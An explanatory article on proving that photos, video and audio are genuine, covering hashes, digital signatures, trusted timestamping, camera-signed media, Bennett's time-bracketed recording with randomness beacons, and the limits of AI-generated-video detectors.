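# Proving That Footage Is Real: Time Bounds, Camera Signatures and the Labelling of AI-Generated Media

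## What a recording can be asked to prove

Media authentication means establishing where a photograph, video or sound recording came from, when it was made, and whether it has been altered. Courts and newsrooms did this long before computers, mostly by questioning the person who held the camera. Video generators have made it harder, because someone with no footage can now type a description and get a convincing clip.

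At IBM in the 1990s, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed proving that a recording was made between two moments, so that a forger would have only the time between them to work in. Some cameras and phones now sign each picture as they take it, and AI companies attach labels and hidden watermarks to what their systems generate. These methods establish different things and depend on trust in different parties, though people tend to describe them all as ways of showing that footage is "real". *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of the field, reports general confusion about the purpose and limits of such methods.

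### An arrest, filmed and generated

Suppose a woman films an arrest with her phone. The video lasts 60 seconds and shows a police officer forcing a man to the ground. She posts it the same evening, a Tuesday. On Thursday the police department calls her video a fake. By then a second clip is circulating that shows the same street, officer and man, but in this one the man swings at the officer first. Somebody made it that day by typing a description into a video generator.

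In January 2026 federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, and a Facebook page then posted a clip in which the handgun they had taken from him goes off in an agent's hand. A *Fact Check* (2026) by the site Lead Stories found that an AI tool had made the clip from a real video of that moment, adding a muzzle flash, smoke and sparks. The caption called it "AI enhanced". WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people film human rights abuses, described how people used altered images of the same killing to discredit the authentic footage. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. Once everybody knows that fakes exist, someone embarrassed by a real recording can claim it is fake. According to the journalism institute Poynter, politicians "and even police" have learned to do so.

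### Why looking does not settle it

The obvious response is to examine both clips closely or run them through software that searches for traces of generation. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on similar footage in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* They collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters, public-safety incidents and similar events, then had nine video generators produce rival versions from each clip's first frame and a written description. Some commercial services refused some requests, leaving 16,056 generated clips. Twenty reviewers watched a mixture of real and generated clips without knowing where any clip came from. They judged clips to be generated 60.3% of the time when the clips were generated and 22.8% of the time when they were real.

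Given those two rates, one viewer's opinion is fairly weak evidence. If the arrest video is equally likely to be real or generated, a viewer's verdict of "generated" raises the probability that it is generated to about 73% (0.603 divided by the sum of 0.603 and 0.228), and a verdict of "real" raises the probability that it is real to about 68%. Even if the video came straight from the witness's phone, more than one viewer in five would agree in good faith with the police that it was generated.

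Software did no better. Seven conventional detectors had average AUC scores between 43.9% and 57.3%, depending on the generator. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random generated clip as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 50%. Liang and colleagues also tested multimodal language models trained specially for this task, which detected 46.0% of the generated clips on average. To imitate sharing on social media, the researchers then re-encoded the files, halved the resolution, cut the frame rate to eight frames per second and added a news badge, which reduced the detection rate to 1.4%.

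Retraining can improve detectors, at least for a while. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) retrained the best detector in their tests using clips from one recent open-source generator. Its AUC rose above 93% on three of four commercial generators but stayed near 70% on the fourth. Retraining on clips from a different generator made the detector slightly worse overall. A good score against known generators is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work on a new one.

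Even a careful examination may come too late to matter. The Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM had three expert teams examine a disputed video of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Some tools had flagged odd pixels around a coffee cup, which the experts attributed to the contrast between the cup and the jacket behind it. None of the teams found significant signs of AI manipulation, but by then the public had decided the video was AI-manipulated.

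### Five claims inside the word "genuine"

When the witness insists that her video is genuine and the police deny it, they could be disagreeing about any of five things:

1. The file is unchanged since some earlier moment.
2. The file existed by a certain time. Proof of this is an *upper bound*.
3. Somebody made the recording after a certain time. Proof of this is a *lower bound*.
4. A camera sensor produced the picture.
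5. The scene was what it appears to be, in the place and with the people it seems to show.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review from Tencent, recommends judging every method by the claim it can support. The arrest shows why, since each claim on the list can be true while the next one is false.

The maker of the generated clip publishes it on Thursday, and on Friday every copy still matches that file bit for bit. The file is unchanged since Thursday, but it did not exist on Tuesday, when the arrest took place. A file can only be called unchanged since a particular time, and a forger will choose a time after the forgery. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Grotesque Engagement Farmers Are Using AI to Manipulate Real Arrest Footage*, reported on TikTok users who alter real arrest videos so that officers appear to kiss and grope the women they are detaining.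 Each of those files may be identical to the one its uploader posted, but it needs to be compared with the one that came off the camera.

An upper bound on when the footage was made rules out that trick. If the witness's video was online ten minutes after the arrest, nobody can have spent the following days fabricating it. But the upload could still be a two-year-old recording of another arrest on a similar street, because an upper bound shows only that the footage existed by a certain time.

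To rule out old footage, a recording has to contain something nobody could have known earlier, such as the day's newspaper in a hostage photograph. But an AI generator can draw Tuesday's front page about as easily as a camera can photograph it. A generated clip could therefore contain valid proof that it was made no earlier than Tuesday morning, even though no camera recorded it.

A real sensor also does not guarantee a real scene. Somebody could film the generated clip as it plays on a good monitor, which is called *recapture*, or actors could stage the arrest. Viewers could also misread accurate footage, as happened in Colorado on 30 November 2026. A bystander's video showed a uniformed officer holding a woman face down on a residential street while her small child reached for her, and people online took it for an immigration arrest. Rahman (2026), in *Police release video after mom's arrest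 mistaken for ICE detention*, reported that the officer was a local sheriff's deputy who had come about a towing dispute. Proof that the bystander's phone had recorded the video would not have shown viewers their mistake.

Disproving one claim also does not disprove the others. If the witness blurs a child's face before posting, her file is no longer the one her phone recorded. A police spokesman could truthfully announce that the video "has been altered", but the arrest would still have happened.

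### Hashes, signatures and the people behind them

Cryptography handles the "unchanged" claim well, and the tools it uses there turn up in nearly every scheme for the other claims.

The basic tool is the *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, any change to the file gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash as the first. SHA-256, a widely used procedure, produces 64 characters whether the input is a word or a feature film. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ by a single bit in a computer's memory.

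Suppose the witness computes the hash of her video on Tuesday night and her lawyer writes it down. If somebody produces a copy a year later with four frames missing, anyone can hash it and see that the result doesn't match the lawyer's note. A copy that a messaging app had merely compressed would fail in the same way, and the comparison doesn't show how much has changed or why. Young and colleagues also describe "soft" hashes, which stay the same through small edits. These find similar files rather than identical ones and can produce false matches, so the Microsoft team advises having a person review the results.

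That example relied on the lawyer's note because a hash doesn't show who computed it. A forger can compute one for the forged copy and present it as the original's. A *digital signature* ties the hash to somebody. The signer holds a secret key and a mathematically linked public key. The signer's software hashes the file and combines the hash with the secret key to make the signature. Anyone can then hash the file they received and use the public key to test the result against the signature. The test succeeds only if the file is the one that the holder of the secret key signed. Gillmor and Stanley, a technologist and a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), explain the idea with a bystander who films an officer using force, and they stress that changing one bit of the video invalidates the signature.

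The checker still needs to know whose public key it is. A *certificate* is a statement that a given key belongs to a given company, program or device, signed by a certification authority, an organisation whose business is checking such things. Checking tools come with a *list of trusted signers*, the parties whose statements they accept. The maker of the generated clip can create a pair of keys, issue himself a certificate that reads "phone camera", and sign the clip. The signature will be mathematically valid, and the tool can detect the deception only because his name is not on the list.

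Somebody therefore has to decide who goes on the list, and the ACLU objects to this. In its example, a teenager writes a photo editor at home, and a newspaper cannot tell whether the teenager guards the secret key and signs only honest material. The newspaper will end up trusting a few large vendors such as Adobe, Microsoft and Apple, and footage from anyone else will look suspect. Young and colleagues write as insiders, since Microsoft co-founded the main standards body for signed media records, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). They want certificates to reflect how secure a device is, and they want the lists updated after security incidents. They also state that a valid record "is not proof that the content is true", because confidence in the content depends on confidence in the signer.

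### Three situations

How far any of this gets the witness depends on who is trying to convince whom.

She is an honest maker facing a sceptic. She was there, she filmed it, and she is willing to take some trouble, but the police and perhaps a judge have no reason to take her word. Bennett (2020), in *What math and physics can do to combat fake videos*, argues that someone like her can use an ordinary phone with an internet connection to make videos that are rather hard to fake, and very hard to fake with the help of public sources of random numbers. He also argues that others can verify these videos without trusting the maker or any central authority. But she has to do this when she films. If she only thinks of it on Thursday, after the police statement, she can still prove that the file existed on Thursday, but that is of little use to her.

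A method that relies on the maker's good behaviour can help the witness, but it doesn't help when nobody can trust the maker or the device. The 60 seconds might come from an anonymous account, or from the police department's own body camera, and be offered by someone with a motive to deceive. The cryptography is the same, but the suspect now operates it. Gillmor and Stanley note that such a person could, among other things, extract the camera's secret key, feed the camera a false location signal, or film a monitor. Young and colleagues conclude that signed records from a conventional offline camera cannot give high-confidence results unless protected hardware inside the device does the signing.

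The remaining case is a clip that no camera recorded. In December 2026 another Lead Stories *Fact Check* (2026) examined supposed body-camera footage of immigration officers arresting a "Judge Nadine Achebe Coleman" at a farmers' market in Virginia and concluded, citing a commercial detector, that AI had generated it. Such a clip has no original to compare it with, no moment of filming to bracket and no camera that could have signed it. An upper bound still applies, because a generated file, like any other, exists from some moment on. Beyond that, a viewer can at most learn which service produced the clip, and only if the service left a label or watermark that is still there. Without one, the clip reaches the viewer with no evidence attached, as does a genuine video whose maker took no precautions.

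## Proving that a file existed by a certain time

On Tuesday night, before the police have disputed anything, the witness can send the hash of her video, without the video, to a public record instead of leaving the hash with a lawyer. This costs almost nothing, and the record's keeper notes when the hash arrives. When she produces the video on Thursday, its hash matches the entry dated Tuesday, so this exact file must have existed by Tuesday. This works because "a hash value must follow its associated document in time", as Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) put it in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*.

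The hash reveals nothing about the footage, so she can do this before deciding whether to release it. The hard part is the record, because if its keeper can add a backdated entry, the proof depends on the keeper's honesty.

### Linking each receipt to its neighbours

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, start from a service that adds the date to each hash it receives and signs the result. The signature stops clients from writing their own receipts, but a bribed service could still sign Thursday's file with Tuesday's date. To prevent this, they put a piece of each receipt into the next one. The *n*th receipt is

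Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, yₙ, Lₙ), where Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁)).

Here t is the time, ID is the client's number, and y is the hash the client sent. The linking part, L, contains those three items from the previous request, plus a hash of the previous receipt's linking part. Once the next request arrives, the service also tells the client who made that request.

Suppose the next request after the witness's came from a dentist who was timestamping patient records. A sceptic can ask the dentist for his receipt, which must contain the hash of the witness's video. On Thursday, the service could not insert a forged clip at that point without changing a receipt that the dentist already holds. The service cannot post-date a clip either, because it cannot know which requests will arrive just before the later date.

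Haber and Stornetta admit that one fraud remains possible, a fake chain of receipts "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger". *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* describes a collusion attack that back-dates documents, and traces it to the scheme's reliance on stated clock times alone.

Printing the latest hash publicly protects against fake chains. The company Surety has used the linked scheme since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), and photographs from 2018 show Haber with the current hash circled in the *New York Times*. Libraries keep the newspaper, so Surety cannot secretly change anything that came before a printed hash. Someone who distrusts the company can still rely on the printing date, but not on the exact minute in the receipt.

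Haber and Stornetta also proposed a version with no central service. Software uses the file's hash to choose, say, 20 members of a public directory, and each of them signs and dates the hash. A forger needs a file whose hash leads to a list made up only of accomplices. If a tenth of the members are corrupt, finding one takes about 10²⁰ attempts on average.

### One published value for a million files

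A newspaper won't print a line for every client, so Bayer and his co-authors used a *hash tree* to combine many hashes into one. With four files, A, B, C and D, the service first hashes each file. It then joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, and does the same with C and D. Finally, it joins those two results and hashes them to get a single value, the root, and publishes only that.

The owner of C keeps the file, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. To check the proof, anyone can hash C, combine it with D's hash, combine the result with the A–B hash, and see whether the final hash matches the published root. Doubling the number of files adds only one hash to each proof. For a million files, each proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes in total. The proof must also record whether each hash goes on the left or the right.

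### Stamping authorities and Bitcoin

Most businesses use a standard with no chain or tree, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), better known as RFC 3161. A time-stamping authority receives a hash and returns a signed token containing the hash, a serial number and the time to the second. The authority must use a key reserved for this purpose and must not put the client's identity in the token. The verifier has to trust the authority's clock, its honesty and its protection of the secret key. A thief who copies the key can issue tokens for any past date, after which nobody can trust the genuine tokens either, unless the authority kept a log that distinguishes them from the forgeries. Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities as one safeguard.

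OpenTimestamps replaces the authority with Bitcoin, a payment ledger that thousands of computers copy and extend by one block about every ten minutes. Peter Todd, the Bitcoin developer who created it, describes servers that gather the hashes that arrive each second into a tree and later put one combined value into a Bitcoin transaction. The user gets a provisional proof in about a second and can complete it some hours later. The finished proof is a list of steps, each adding bytes or hashing the result, that ends at the header of a particular block. Although the servers can fail, they cannot fake a stamp, because a verifier checks the result against Bitcoin.

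The verifier trusts Bitcoin's network and its rather imprecise clock. Todd expects a block's stated time to be right to within two or three hours, and almost certainly within a day. That is precise enough to show that the witness's video is older than Thursday's press statement, but not to rebut an accusation that she made it later the same evening. Starling Lab, a Stanford group that authenticates records for journalism, history and law, recommends in *Time for Trusted Timestamping* (2024) using a reputable RFC 3161 authority unless a project has to avoid trusting anyone. It suggests that archivists use both methods and several authorities.

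Recent news strengthens the case for using both. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive systems to speed up their move to newer cryptography, because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that weaken some cryptographic systems now in use. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the algorithms the agency told operators to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many digital signatures rely on, are probably broken or much weaker than previously thought. The US standards agency has named no algorithms, as Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Britain's cyber agency calls the discovery valid but sees "no immediate threat", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

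If Valsorda is right, an attacker with enough resources could work out the secret key of any authority that signs with such a curve, and back-date tokens. The list that Valsorda quotes covers key exchange, signatures and certificates, but not hashes. Bitcoin's payments rely on a 256-bit curve too, but an OpenTimestamps proof consists only of hashes.

Owners of old tokens can protect them by stamping again with a sounder method before anyone can exploit the weakness in the old one. Haber and Stornetta suggested this in 1991 but got a detail wrong, and a year later they and Bayer corrected it by requiring the owner to stamp the file and the old certificate together. If the owner renews only the certificate and the old hash function later fails, a forger could find a different file that fits the same certificate. *Future-Proof Digital Timestamping* (Johnson, 2021) applies the idea to Bitcoin,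 suggesting that someone could stamp its whole ledger inside its successor. The chain of proof breaks if there is ever a period with no working ledger to take the next stamp.

### Publishing without a stamping service

*Improvements to Time Bracketed Authentication* (Bennett, 2003) proposes a way to establish upper bounds, which Bennett calls future time brackets, without depending on any one company or network. It uses several independent websites that he calls hash-and-publish services. The witness hashes her video and sends the hash to each site, anonymously if she likes. Each site hashes it again and permanently posts the result with the time. The first hash keeps the operators from seeing the video, and the second prevents a malicious user from making a site publish something libellous. A verifier has to believe only that most of the sites are honest and still running.

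He also considers someone who has secretly filmed a war crime and has no access to post, telephone or internet. She buries the tape, prints a 16-character hash of the video on a thousand slips of paper, and scatters them around the neighbourhood. When she digs up the tape years later, people who found slips can testify to the date, and the tape must be older than that. The verifier relies on the testimony of many strangers who had no idea what the characters meant. Starling Lab's *Timestamp Verification* describes a loosely related prototype, built by the lab, that registers pictures by text message when the photographer is offline.

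Sixteen characters are too few today because they give only a 64-bit hash. A forger would need about 18 billion billion attempts to match a slip already in circulation, which a large data centre could manage. Preparing two different videos with the same short hash in advance takes only around five billion attempts, which an ordinary computer can make in an afternoon. The slips should carry all 64 characters.

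### Many versions, one revealed

A forger can get around timestamps without breaking them by stamping several versions of a record and waiting to see which one he needs. In Todd's example, a colleague claims to have said Y in a chat, not X. Anyone who knew in advance that the difference would matter could have stamped two conflicting logs and discarded one.

The same trick works on the arrest. On Tuesday evening a friend of the officer generates one clip in which the man swings first, another in which he reaches for a knife and a third in which he runs, and timestamps them all. By Thursday he knows what the other bystanders saw and releases the clip that fits best. The rest remain in the public record only as strings of characters that nobody can interpret. Covering every combination of ten yes-or-no details would take 1,024 clips, but a hash tree lets him cover them all with one timestamp.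 His main cost is generating the clips, which is getting cheaper.

The main constraint on a forger is that he must know what to fake before the file is timestamped. Haber and Stornetta call a document *tamper-unpredictable* if the motive or the knowledge needed to falsify it arose only long afterwards. They thought this covered most photographs and videos, and concluded that no other algorithm could do more than timestamping for their credibility. The term fits a shop's security footage from a day when nothing seemed to happen, but not footage of an arrest, where bystanders know within a minute what will be disputed.

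An institution can limit the trick by committing to a complete list of its files. Haber and Stornetta suggest that a company record a hash of every document in a daily log and timestamp the log. The log would also reveal whether documents had since disappeared. If a police department did this with its body cameras, a suppressed clip would leave an entry with no matching file. A private individual keeps no such log, and the anonymity that protects Bennett's war-crimes witness also protects someone who submits fifty versions.

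Timestamping also does not distinguish real files from fakes. The authority never receives the file, and RFC 3161 forbids it to examine the hash beyond checking its length, so the generated clip can get a valid stamp on Thursday. If the witness did not timestamp the real footage, only the fake will have a certificate, and anyone who thinks "timestamped" means "authentic" will prefer it. Haber and Stornetta write that a stamp is, in general, evidence only that a document has not been back-dated.

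### Files older than the generators

Proof that a file existed by an early enough date can still show that the picture is real. If nobody on that date could have produced the file without a camera, then a camera produced it. Starling Lab calls this "proof of technology". Its projects include registering field footage with Reuters and a collection of drawings by Ukrainian children. It also urges archives to register historical records, so that later readers can tell them from synthetic ones.

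The argument depends on when the file was stamped, not when the event happened. If an archive digitises a 1991 videotape and stamps the file in 2026, the stamp rules out only fakes made with tools that appeared after 2026. Badr (2024) therefore argues in *We Owe it to the Future to Certify the Past* that archives should stamp their existing holdings now. Badr imagines a debate in 2100 about whether coral reefs ever existed, in which real footage from 2000 looks less convincing than fakes made with the generators of 2100. A stamp would let people judge the old footage against the tools that existed when it was stamped.

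How much that helps varies with the date and the kind of picture:

- **2017.** A street scene with a crowd, stamped that year, is strong evidence, since faking it would have taken a film studio or a very skilled editor. A close-up of a politician talking is weaker. Bennett was already citing a 1997 program, Video Rewrite, that could make John F. Kennedy appear to say things he never said.
- **2022 and 2023.** Tools that produce photographs from a typed description reached the public. A photograph stamped in 2021 is on much firmer ground than one stamped two years later, while most video still had some protection.
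- **2026.** The argument fails for ordinary short clips, as the tests by Liang and colleagues showed.

So the witness cannot claim that her video is older than the generators. A stamp from 2026 still helps because it rules out every generator built later. An examiner in 2040 would have a limited set of generators to test for, and the retraining experiments described earlier suggest that detectors do much better on generators they have seen. Tools that nobody released would still be missing from the set. Badr concedes that a sufficiently well-funded organisation can make a convincing fake at any date, so a stamp indicates how much a fake would have cost. Faking several stamped videos of the same event from different people would have cost more.

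Nick Doty, commenting on Badr's essay, raised a more awkward problem. Most genuine videos will never get a stamp in time, so a forger can claim that his is one of them. An archive can answer this by stamping everything it holds, and there has been one attempt on that scale. In *How OpenTimestamps 'Carbon Dated' (almost) The Entire Internet With One Bitcoin Transaction*, Todd describes stamping about 750 million files from the Internet Archive in 2017. Even a corrupt administrator who later planted a file there could not give it the early stamp that the other files have.

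Todd's first pass missed a whole year of files, however, and some items lacked the date field that the software searched for. Keeping the proofs available was harder. In an online exchange, a user named verpcr pointed out that the page hosting them had been down for over five years. Todd answered that integration with the Archive had made no progress, partly because some people there wanted nothing to do with Bitcoin. The root is still in the ledger, but nobody can use it to date a file without the short list of hashes that connects the two. Archives that stamp their collections now will have to store those lists with the files. They would also do well to stamp samples of what current generators can produce, because a historian in 2060 will otherwise have to guess what was possible in 2026.

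## Proving that a recording was made after a certain time

In 1978 the Red Brigades, an Italian terrorist group, were holding the politician Aldo Moro when the newspaper *La Repubblica* ran the headline "Moro assassinato?" ("Moro murdered?"). His captors photographed him with that issue in his hands, so the picture could not be older than the newspaper. It did not prove that he was still alive in the days that followed, because they could have killed him after taking it, as a conversation in the Italian magazine Doppiozero points out.

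The witness's timestamped video has no such lower bound, so the police can still say that it shows an older arrest.

In January 2017, some followers of WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange believed he was dead, so he read out the hash of Bitcoin block 447506, the newest at the time, during a live broadcast. The hash served the same purpose as the newspaper in a hostage photo. CoinDesk's *Julian Assange Just Read Out a Bitcoin Block Hash* (2017) reports that he made a small mistake on the first attempt and that viewers typed "DEAD" into the chat. A transcript in the International Business Times gives the block number as 445706, which would be almost two weeks older, so a verifier would have to check the recording. Assange also suggested spelling out the hash in sign language, which would be harder to fake than a voice.

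Constellation Research's *Julian Assange quoting blockchain hash does not prove he's alive* (2017) objected that the day's newspaper would have served equally well. A newspaper gives the same kind of proof, but it fixes the earliest possible recording time only to the day, while a block hash fixes it to about ten minutes. Both work as a *beacon*, a public source of values that nobody can know in advance and everybody can look up afterwards.

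### Why the value has to change the scene

The witness could paste the latest block hash into her video's description field and then timestamp the file. That would prove only that somebody pasted the hash on Tuesday evening. The footage itself could be two years old, because nothing in the picture depends on the hash.

Showing the hash inside the picture is only a little better. The online essay *Proof of posteriority* describes a forger who films a blank sheet of paper, waits for the hash to be published, then adds it to the footage by computer. This takes little computing, so he can timestamp the result almost at once. A beacon value gives a useful lower bound only if it changes the recording in ways that take a long time to fake.

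Given an honest record, the upper bound depends only on the hash. The lower bound also depends on Bennett's assumption that nobody can simulate the beacon's effect on the scene in real time. If somebody can, a fake video can match every published hash. Bennett writes that the lower bound involves "not only mathematics and computational complexity but also physics", and perhaps biomechanics and psychology. Faster computers directly help someone rendering a scene, though they do very little to help someone searching for a matching hash.

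### The 1998 design

Bennett, DiVincenzo and Linsker first set out the scheme in *Digital recording system with time-bracketed authentication by on-line challenges*, a patent that IBM applied for in 1996 and obtained in 1998. It addresses a gap left by timestamps, which can show that a recording existed by a certain date but not that it was made after one. In the patent's example, a motorist who is blameless in a small accident photographs his car for the insurer without mentioning that most of the damage came from an earlier crash that was his fault. A timestamp would not expose him, because the damage was there by the stamped date.

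Their apparatus works in a cycle of one second:

1. A trusted source generates a random 64-bit number from a physical process such as electrical noise and broadcasts it. An archive stores the number with its time of emission.
2. The first 32 bits select one of about 4.3 billion scan patterns for an infrared laser, which sweeps over most of the scene several times within the second. The other 32 bits set the aim and zoom of a second camera mounted beside the main one.
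3. The cameras record the scene with these effects in it.
4. At the end of the second, the apparatus computes a hash of everything it recorded and sends it to a trusted repository, which notes when it arrived.

To check the tape years later, a verifier looks up the archived numbers and works out where the laser should have pointed and what the second camera should have shown. If the footage agrees with both, the verifier hashes it and compares the result with the repository's entry. A match means somebody made that second of video after the number came out and before the hash arrived. The owner can keep the tape in the meantime, because any later edit would change its hash.

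To fake the laser effect, a forger has to compute how the beam would have lit each surface in a scene he recorded earlier. To fake the zoom, he needs realistic detail of every part of the scene, since he can't tell which part the camera will magnify for the next number.

For interviews, the patent adds equipment that acts on the subject. A monitor can tell them to raise a hand or speak a certain word, a loud noise or bright flash can startle them, and a fan can blow their hair and clothes at varying speeds. Bennett later suggested actions that are easy to perform and hard to render, such as blowing soap bubbles, with the beacon choosing the action and its timing. The operator must publish the rule that turns numbers into effects before recording, because otherwise they could invent a rule to fit a finished tape.

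Sound needs a much tighter schedule because a soundtrack contains less information and is quicker to fake. The patent proposes loudspeakers that click in a pattern set by the beacon, several high-quality microphones to catch the echoes of the room, and a time window of a few milliseconds. Bennett also tried tying the sound to the picture by having the speaker's voice control the brightness of a lamp in the foreground. The lamp's highlights and shadows changed with the speech, while daylight from a window stayed constant. Anyone who replaced the soundtrack would also have had to change the lighting in the video.

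All of this is designed for cameras and operators that nobody trusts. The verifier relies only on the footage and the archived numbers and hashes, not on any statement from the camera. Bennett contrasts this with a prototype camera that Eastman Kodak built for the US Air Force, which signed and time-stamped its own images. Someone could defeat that camera by colluding with the manufacturer or tampering with the device. Dishonest staff could still destroy a tape, decline to record one or hire actors, but the actors would have to perform in front of the apparatus at the stated time.

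The patent includes a fallback that gives up this advantage. When the recorder has no connection, a sealed module inside it can generate the numbers and store the hashes. The module's makers would embed it in epoxy threaded with wire, so that cutting into it changes the wire's electrical resistance. The verifier then has to trust the module, and therefore whoever built it.

### How fast the forger has to be

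Suppose the hash of a segment must reach the repository within *D* seconds of the beacon value that affected it. The forger loses *l* seconds to delays, such as receiving the value, starting his software and sending the hash. His machine renders *r* seconds of video for each second it runs, so a segment lasting *d* seconds takes *d*/*r* seconds. His fake succeeds if

*l* + *d*/*r* ≤ *D*.

With one-second segments, a three-second deadline and a half-second delay, a machine that renders at a quarter of real time (*r* = 0.25) needs 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 seconds and misses the deadline, while one that renders in real time (*r* = 1) needs 1.5 seconds and meets it. The slowest speed that meets the deadline is *d*/(*D* − *l*) = 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times real time.

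Shortening the deadline raises that speed, but *D* must exceed *d* by at least the time it takes to send a hash, because an honest camera needs *d* seconds to film a segment of *d* seconds. Against a forger who renders in real time, the only protection left is the difference between his delays and the camera's. If he renders faster than real time, he can also make up for some extra delay. *Proof of posteriority* gives the same limit, with the scheme failing once rendering a clip takes no longer than playing it.

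A forger can also raise the *r* in this condition more easily than it seems, because he only has to render what depends on the beacon. He can spend a week on the street, the faces and the punch, then add only the moving light or the commanded gesture on the night. If there are few possible effects, he can prepare all of them. The patent illustrates its public rules with a fan that speeds up after five ones in a row and slows down after five zeros, so a forger could prepare all three possibilities at any moment (faster, slower and unchanged). A menu of twenty gestures needs twenty clips, provided the subject returns to the same resting pose after each. Nobody can prepare 4.3 billion laser patterns, though a blurry or heavily compressed video may make many of them look alike.

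Extra machines help a forger in two ways. In the example, a forger who renders at 0.4 of real time can finish any one segment just before its deadline, but each segment takes 2.5 seconds and a new value arrives every second. One machine would fall further behind with each segment, but three machines taking turns would keep up indefinitely. If the software can also split a single segment between machines, the rendering speed *r* goes up.

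A recording that met the condition when it was filmed remains good evidence after computers improve, as long as people agree that nobody could have rendered it in time on that date. *Proof of posteriority* concedes that somebody could always claim that an adversary secretly had the technology already.

### When the beacon is dishonest

The forger's deadline starts when he learns the beacon's value. If an accomplice with access to the beacon tells him the value an hour early, a three-second deadline becomes 3,603 seconds, which is enough time for a machine that renders at a thousandth of real time to make the segment.

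This kind of sabotage is easy to do and very hard to detect. *Trust Enhancement by Multiple Random Beacons* describes an operator who broadcasts perfectly random digits that he generated long before and leaked. An honest operator could also have bought hardware in which the supplier hid a small program that computes all later digits from the first few hundred random ones. To help an accomplice who missed the start, the device could treat a particular 40-bit string as a signal that the next 200 bits were fresh random ones from which to start again. Testing the output would probably reveal nothing, because cryptographers believe that well-designed programs of this sort produce digits that no feasible test can tell from random ones.

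The witness can combine several beacons run by different people. Tossing her own coins wouldn't avoid the problem, because the police have no reason to believe that she tossed them that evening.

The simplest way to combine two strings is XOR, which compares them bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. For example, the XOR of 0110 and 1010 is 1100. If either string is random and unknown to the forger, the result is too, whatever the other one is. The same holds for more than two strings, so a combination of ten beacons needs only one honest operator.

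But this fails if a dishonest operator publishes last. He can read the other values, calculate which string would give the total he wants, and publish it. Bennett and Smolin propose that the beacons publish so nearly simultaneously that no signal, even at the speed of light, could get from one to another in time. Two beacons 3,000 kilometres apart would have to publish within about ten milliseconds of each other.

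Bennett proposed a more practical remedy in 2003. Each beacon picks its random value a few seconds early and immediately publishes the value's hash. When it later publishes the value, anyone can check it against the hash. Every operator therefore commits to a value before seeing anyone else's, and users ignore any beacon whose value doesn't match its hash.

Allowing beacons to be left out creates a smaller problem. A dishonest operator can wait for the others to reveal their values, compute the total with and without his own, and reveal his only if he prefers that total. One operator can choose between two outcomes, and ten working together can choose among 1,024, which would be useful to a forger with a stock of prepared clips. *Commit-Reveal²* (2025), written for blockchain software, addresses this last-revealer attack by randomising the order in which participants reveal. *A Reference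 for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a procedure that discards the whole attempt if any value is missing or wrong, so an operator can still spoil an attempt, but everybody will see that he did.

If the beacons cannot commit to their values in advance and might react to one another, Bennett and Smolin recommend using them in rotation, with the first value from the first beacon, the second from the second, and so on. Suppose there are five beacons, an unknown one of them is corrupt, and the witness's 60-second video responds to a new value every second. With rotation, the forger knows 12 of the 60 values beforehand and has to render the other 48 seconds live. If the witness instead uses a single beacon, or XORs all five when the last to publish could be the corrupt one, there is a one-in-five chance that the forger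 knows all 60 values beforehand.

The average unpredictability is four fifths in both cases, so Bennett and Smolin use a stricter measure, *min-entropy*, which depends only on the probability *p* that the forger's best guess at the entire sequence is right. For a sequence of *N* bits, the min-entropy per bit is −log₂(*p*)/*N*. If the sequence has 1,000 bits, taking turns leaves 800 to guess, so *p* is 2⁻⁸⁰⁰ and the min-entropy per bit is 0.8. With the single beacon, *p* is at least one fifth, which gives at most about 0.002. With *n* beacons of which *k* are corrupt, taking turns gives (*n* − *k*)/*n*. XOR gives 1 when the beacons cannot influence each other and close to 0 when the latest one can. For video, a partly predictable sequence is still usable, as long as there is no chance that the forger knows all of it.

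Bennett and Smolin also warn against simply hashing the beacons' values together. With enough computing power, a corrupt operator who publishes last can try different values until the first several dozen bits of the hash are the ones he wants. Kelsey and colleagues can safely hash the values together because their beacons commit to their values before revealing them.

### Beacons that are running now

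NIST has run a randomness beacon since 2013 and still labels the current version a beta. The beacon publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds in a release called a pulse. Each pulse has a number, a time, a signature and, like Haber and Stornetta's receipts, a hash linking it to the one before. According to Kelsey and colleagues, a verifier needs fewer than 200 pulses to confirm the link between two that are 50 years apart, which matters for footage that may come to court decades later.

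NIST's operators could in principle calculate a long run of pulses in advance. To limit this, the design lets them insert an unpredictable value from an outside source, and they cannot calculate that pulse or any later one until the value is known. Each pulse also commits to a random value that the beacon will release a minute later, by including its hash. The machine therefore already holds that value, and an insider who could read it might work out the next pulse up to a minute early. In the example above, that would extend the deadline from three seconds to about 63, so a forger working at a sixtieth of real time could succeed. Combining NIST's beacon with an honest one removes this advantage.

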